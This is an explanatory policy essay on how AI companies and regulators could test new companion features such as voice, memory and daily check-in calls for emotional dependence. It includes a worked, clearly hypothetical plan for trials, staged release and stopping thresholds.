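Before OpenAI launched GPT-Live, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders who recommend safeguards, reviewed the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI reports that the group found neither voice model, working without delegation, could plausibly reach the "High" level in any of these areas. OpenAI didn't run the AI research tests because both models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It did test emotional reliance, but the card doesn't describe a similar decision about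 whether those scores, or the extra use that voice might bring, were acceptable.

OpenAI's promise to reassess cybersecurity before giving the voice models more tools is a good example of a feature trigger. It specifies a product change, a risk the change could raise, and a review to complete before the change. The company could similarly promise to reassess emotional reliance before it lets voice sessions start by themselves.

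The three dangers come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional reliance would probably fail the last test because it builds up slowly and a company can respond to it. The framework can apply to a significant new feature on an existing model only if the feature might take the system past a danger level that existing safeguards don't cover. That limit is reasonable for a policy on catastrophes, and OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

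Meta comes closest to having a trigger for voice. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to publishing a new safety report when it adds tools, or new kinds of input or output such as speech, to a released model. This applies only if the change materially increases the model's capabilities in the framework's risk areas of chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. A voice feature that led lonely people to talk for hours wouldn't require a report. Meta also has a mandatory risk review for all new launches, which could cover memory or notifications, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence such a feature would need to pass.

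Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a new assessment of a later version of a model if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Both the framework and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover the risk of harmful manipulation, which Google defines as someone misusing a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. This definition doesn't cover a companion that makes its own users dependent without anyone misusing it.

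Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, and to a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). One of its thresholds depends partly on use: it applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have access to sensitive assets. This threshold addresses sabotage by the AI, but it shows that a company can write a rule about how people use a system as well as what the system can do.

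None of the four companies' frameworks appears to require a review on the grounds that a feature will make people use a product more, or for more personal things. The companies may do such reviews under other policies, but outsiders then have no published rule to hold them to.

### What the law requires of features

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. As enacted, it requires the operator to:

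- tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
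- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027, including how many crisis referrals it made

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties don't include testing a feature before launch. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for ten minutes every night would also never see the three-hour reminder, however attached they became.

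Adding memory to a product can change whether SB 243 applies to it. The law exempts a stand-alone voice-activated speaker if it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. Adding memory to such a speaker might therefore make it a companion chatbot under the law.

China's internet regulator proposed a rule much closer to a feature trigger. Its draft rules on humanlike AI services, published for comment on 27 December 2025, would require a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches such a service or adds related functions. Reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would also trigger an assessment, even if the product stayed the same. The draft also calls for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user explicitly talks of suicide. A company launching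 in China has to follow the final text rather than the draft.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

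OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four. Published on 28 May, it explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's separate law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if new integrations increase risk, and must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Memory or voice could count as such an integration, but the review would still be about the severe risks the code covers.

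The Canadian audit used the list of harmful content in Canada's Bill C-34. The bill was still a proposal when the auditors ran their tests in May and June 2026, so it imposed no legal duties at that time.

### The objection that testing every feature costs too much

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's voice mode several times between July and October 2026. If each change had needed a three-month trial, few would have reached users by the end of the year. Delay also keeps a feature from people it would help, such as those who can't type.

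Testing features together makes the problem worse. Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. More tests also produce more false alarms. A company that checks 20 independent measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the feature has no effect. Results are also hard to compare, because a score for voice with memory in one product may reflect its filters, its users or the month of the test. If a company had to review everything, its approvals might become a formality. Kasneci and Kasneci warn of a similar problem, in which human oversight exists on paper but reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do the job.

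The best reply is that a company can match the test to what the feature changes:

| What changes | Example | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | A new German voice | Rerun the speech tests in German |
| The model's input | A larger memory | Compare answers with the old and new memory |
| Amount of use | A higher daily voice allowance | Randomised release, measuring use and reliance |
| Who uses it | Hands-free speech on a family speaker | Tests with children and guests, then a slow release |
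| Several of these | A spoken daily check-in | All the relevant tests above, plus a trial with volunteers |

AI companies already use this approach for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses automated tests to keep up with frequent launches and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests work. Google can run a light version of its tests first to see whether a model needs the full assessment.

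Testing features in combination is also manageable, since ten features have only 45 pairs and a company can start with those that plausibly affect each other, such as memory and voice. It can run the same core tests at every launch so that results are comparable, and add others as needed.

Some of the burden remains, because dependence takes months to develop and a trial of it must last as long. Someone also has to decide which row of the table a feature belongs in, and a product team in a hurry will be tempted to choose the one that requires the least testing. The company should therefore record its reasons in writing and move the feature to a more demanding row if people use it in unexpected ways. With these safeguards, the objection is a good argument against testing every small change in depth, but a weak one against testing a feature meant to become part of people's evening routine.

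### Who tests when another company builds the product

Suppose a start-up uses GPT-Live-1 to make a companion for recently widowed people. OpenAI knows how it trained the model and can test it with many kinds of memory and instructions, but it doesn't choose the start-up's customers, notifications or filters. The start-up knows those things but can't retrain the model.

The California and EU rules apply to different companies. SB 243 applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California, which here would be the start-up. The EU code's safety chapter applies to the company that provides the model. Neither clearly requires anyone to find out whether this companion makes widowed people lonelier.

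A sensible division gives each company the tests it is better placed to run. The lab would test the model in the settings developers are likely to use, publish which ones it left out, and warn developers before it changes the model. The start-up would then test the finished product with its own memory, messages and customers. There is some precedent for the lab's role, since Google tries to assess the systems others will probably build with its models, at least for severe risks, and Meta publishes a guide for companies that use its models.

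However, a small company can't detect rare harms alone. If the start-up had 2,000 customers and found no cases of a serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.15 per cent. One proposal is for the lab to combine reports from many developers, provided they all use the same definitions and customers consent to sharing the data. Another is for the lab to make a completed product test a condition of access for companions, which would give the start-up a reason to run one.

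### A worked plan for a spoken daily check-in

A hypothetical assistant has 100 million weekly users and already offers voice and memory. Its maker wants to add a daily check-in. At a time the user picks, the assistant would ring their phone and ask aloud how the day went, using its memory of earlier conversations.

This feature combines voice, memory and proactive contact, and people will use it to talk about their lives, so it belongs in the most demanding row of the table. The plan takes 33 weeks from the first meeting to full release.

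| Step | Time | What has precedent | What is a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | 2 weeks | Developers do this for catastrophic risks | Doing it for each major feature |
| Offline tests | 3 weeks | Paired memory tests, simulated users | Long simulated calls, every combination of the three features |
| Trial with volunteers | 10 weeks | The 28-day ChatGPT voice trial | Making a trial a condition of launch |
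| Staged release | 18 weeks | A/B tests that include emotional reliance | Stopping thresholds fixed and published in advance |
| Review after launch | From 6 months | Regular risk reports on models | A year-long comparison group for wellbeing |

### The hazards and the offline tests

The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* explains why the company should consider these features together. Memory can give users the false impression that a system understands and cares about them. A humanlike personality can then encourage them to disclose more, which gives the system more to remember. The company might list these hazards:

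| Hazard | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The check-in replaces an evening call to a friend | Trial, staged release |
| Fixed grievance | Monday's complaint about a sister comes up in every later call | Offline tests with memory on and off |
| Pressure to answer | The assistant sounds hurt after a missed call | Offline tests |
| Missed crisis | A user who is driving can't see a link to a crisis line | Acted calls |
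| Wrong person | A child answers, or a guest's remark enters the memory | Tests in a household |
| Loss | A user feels worse when the calls stop | End of the trial |

The company would test eight versions of the assistant offline, covering every combination of voice, memory and assistant-initiated conversations switched on or off. Simulated users would talk to each version on 14 consecutive evenings. Some would make a mistake, accept a correction and return to the subject a week later. Others would miss calls or ask the assistant to stop calling. Clinicians would check a sample of the automated grades.

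Suppose that these are the shares of 14-evening series with at least one serious failure when the assistant starts the conversation:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2% | 3% |
| Voice | 3% | 7% |

Voice alone adds one percentage point and so does memory alone. If their effects simply added up, the two together would give 4 per cent. The actual figure is 7, so the combination causes an extra three points of failures:

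extra effect of the combination = both − voice only − memory only + neither = 7 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 3

The company would have missed this if it had tested each feature separately, and it could also miss it by running too few tests. The margin of error on the three points would be about five points either way with 200 series per version, and about 1.5 points with 2,500. Running 2,500 series for each of the eight versions would take 280,000 short calls, fewer than the 1.3 million conversations OpenAI analysed to test its forecasts.

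### The trial with volunteers

The trial could borrow from *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which followed 102 adults for 14 days, all of whom had experience of role-play companions. They spent one week using a companion app built for the study and the next week without it. They reported their mood in the app after every five minutes of conversation, up to three times a day, and completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. The researchers also measured loneliness and social anxiety at the start and used the answers to sort people into one healthy group and three vulnerable ones.

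The healthy group stayed fairly stable. The vulnerable groups felt better while using the companion, but their moods fluctuated more afterwards, and in some cases their depression got worse. A company that surveyed people only during or just after a conversation would have missed these later effects. The study had no comparison group without a companion, so it can't show that the companion caused the later decline. It was cheap, though, with participants' vouchers costing at most 4,080 Australian dollars, or 40 each.

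The check-in trial would add random assignment and last longer. The company would randomly assign 800 consenting adults to four equal groups. One would use the product without a check-in, and the others would have a typed check-in with memory, a spoken one without memory, or a spoken one with memory. Participants would use their version for eight weeks, then go two weeks without it. All four groups would answer the same questions about loneliness, depression, dependence and time with other people at the same points. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a similar experiment on manipulation, in which researchers randomly assigned people to different AI conditions or to one without AI, then compared their attitudes before and after.

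The main analysis would compare the groups as assigned, since extra talking is part of the feature's total effect. With 200 people in each group, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. That is a fairly small average difference, but the trial is not nearly sensitive enough to find a harm that affects one person in 500. At least half of the places should go to people who are lonelier than average, because they are the most likely to want the calls. If the company excludes people with serious mental health conditions, as Deng and colleagues did, the check-in will remain untested for them.

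### The staged release and its stopping rules

The company would next offer the check-in to 0.1 per cent of users for two weeks, 1 per cent for four weeks and 5 per cent for twelve weeks, with a control group of the same size each time. Half of the people offered it would get a version without memory, so that the live test also covers the combination of the check-in and memory. The system would skip a call at random on a few evenings, as in a micro-randomised trial, to test whether individual calls help.

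If 0.15 per cent of users normally show signs of emotional reliance, the first stage could detect a rise of about 0.05 percentage points among everyone offered the feature, and the last stage could detect a rise of about 0.007 points. The first stage is therefore mainly for finding faults and obvious harm, and good results from it don't justify skipping the later stages.

The company would set its stopping thresholds before the trial. These are invented, and each compares people offered the check-in with the control group unless it says otherwise:

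| Measure | Stop inviting new users | Turn the feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Users showing emotional reliance | 0.02 points higher | 0.05 points higher |
| Unsafe replies about distress, per 1,000 users | 1.25 times as many | Twice as many |
| Users who say they see friends less than they did | 1 point higher | 3 points higher |
| Users called again after asking for no more calls | Any | More than 1 in 10,000 of those with the feature |
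| Users talking for over an hour a day | Twice as many | No automatic limit |
| A death or serious injury that may involve a call | Immediately | The same day, unless reviewers can rule out the feature's role |

Once enough people have the feature for the comparison-based measures to be reasonably stable, the company should act on the best estimate for each, even if it isn't statistically significant. Heavy use leads to a pause but not an automatic shutdown, because long conversations aren't necessarily harmful.

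The second row counts unsafe replies per user because daily calls could raise the total number of failures even if memory lowered the failure rate.

### Making the decision

The results will probably conflict. Suppose the offline tests show the extra failures from combining voice and memory, the trial shows no clear difference between its groups, and users in the first stage of the release say they love the version with memory. The company should base its decision on the offline result, because the trial was too small to rule out serious failures in a few people and popularity doesn't show that the calls are safe. It could go ahead with the version without memory, change how the system writes its notes, and repeat only the tests that involve memory.

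The person who decides whether to launch a feature shouldn't have a target for daily use. Developers already have similar approval procedures for dangerous capabilities. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests or safeguards before approving a model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Extending these people's authority to a feature's effects on users would be new, but it wouldn't require another department.

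### Review after launch

After a full release, the company would withhold the check-in from 1 per cent of users for a year and compare them with the other users at six and twelve months. It would also monitor ordinary traffic for unsafe replies, as Meta reports doing in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and publish the results whether or not they favour the feature.

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next review. The company would repeat the relevant tests before it replaced the voice model, extended the memory, let the assistant send messages or buy things during a call, or opened the feature to under-18s. OpenAI replaced GPT-Live-1 for paying users after about three months, so a yearly review alone would leave a lot untested. Growth in use should also prompt a review. The company would review the check-in if the number of people talking for over an hour a day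 doubled, even if nobody had changed the software.

It also needs a way to intervene without shutting everything down. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that a system should be able to stop writing to memory when risk builds up over many conversations. Here, the calls could continue while staff found out why the same grievance kept appearing in the notes.

Withdrawing the feature is also risky, because some people will have come to rely on the calls. Unless the feature poses an immediate danger, the company could move them from daily to weekly calls over a month, tell them why, and help them arrange regular contact with someone they know.
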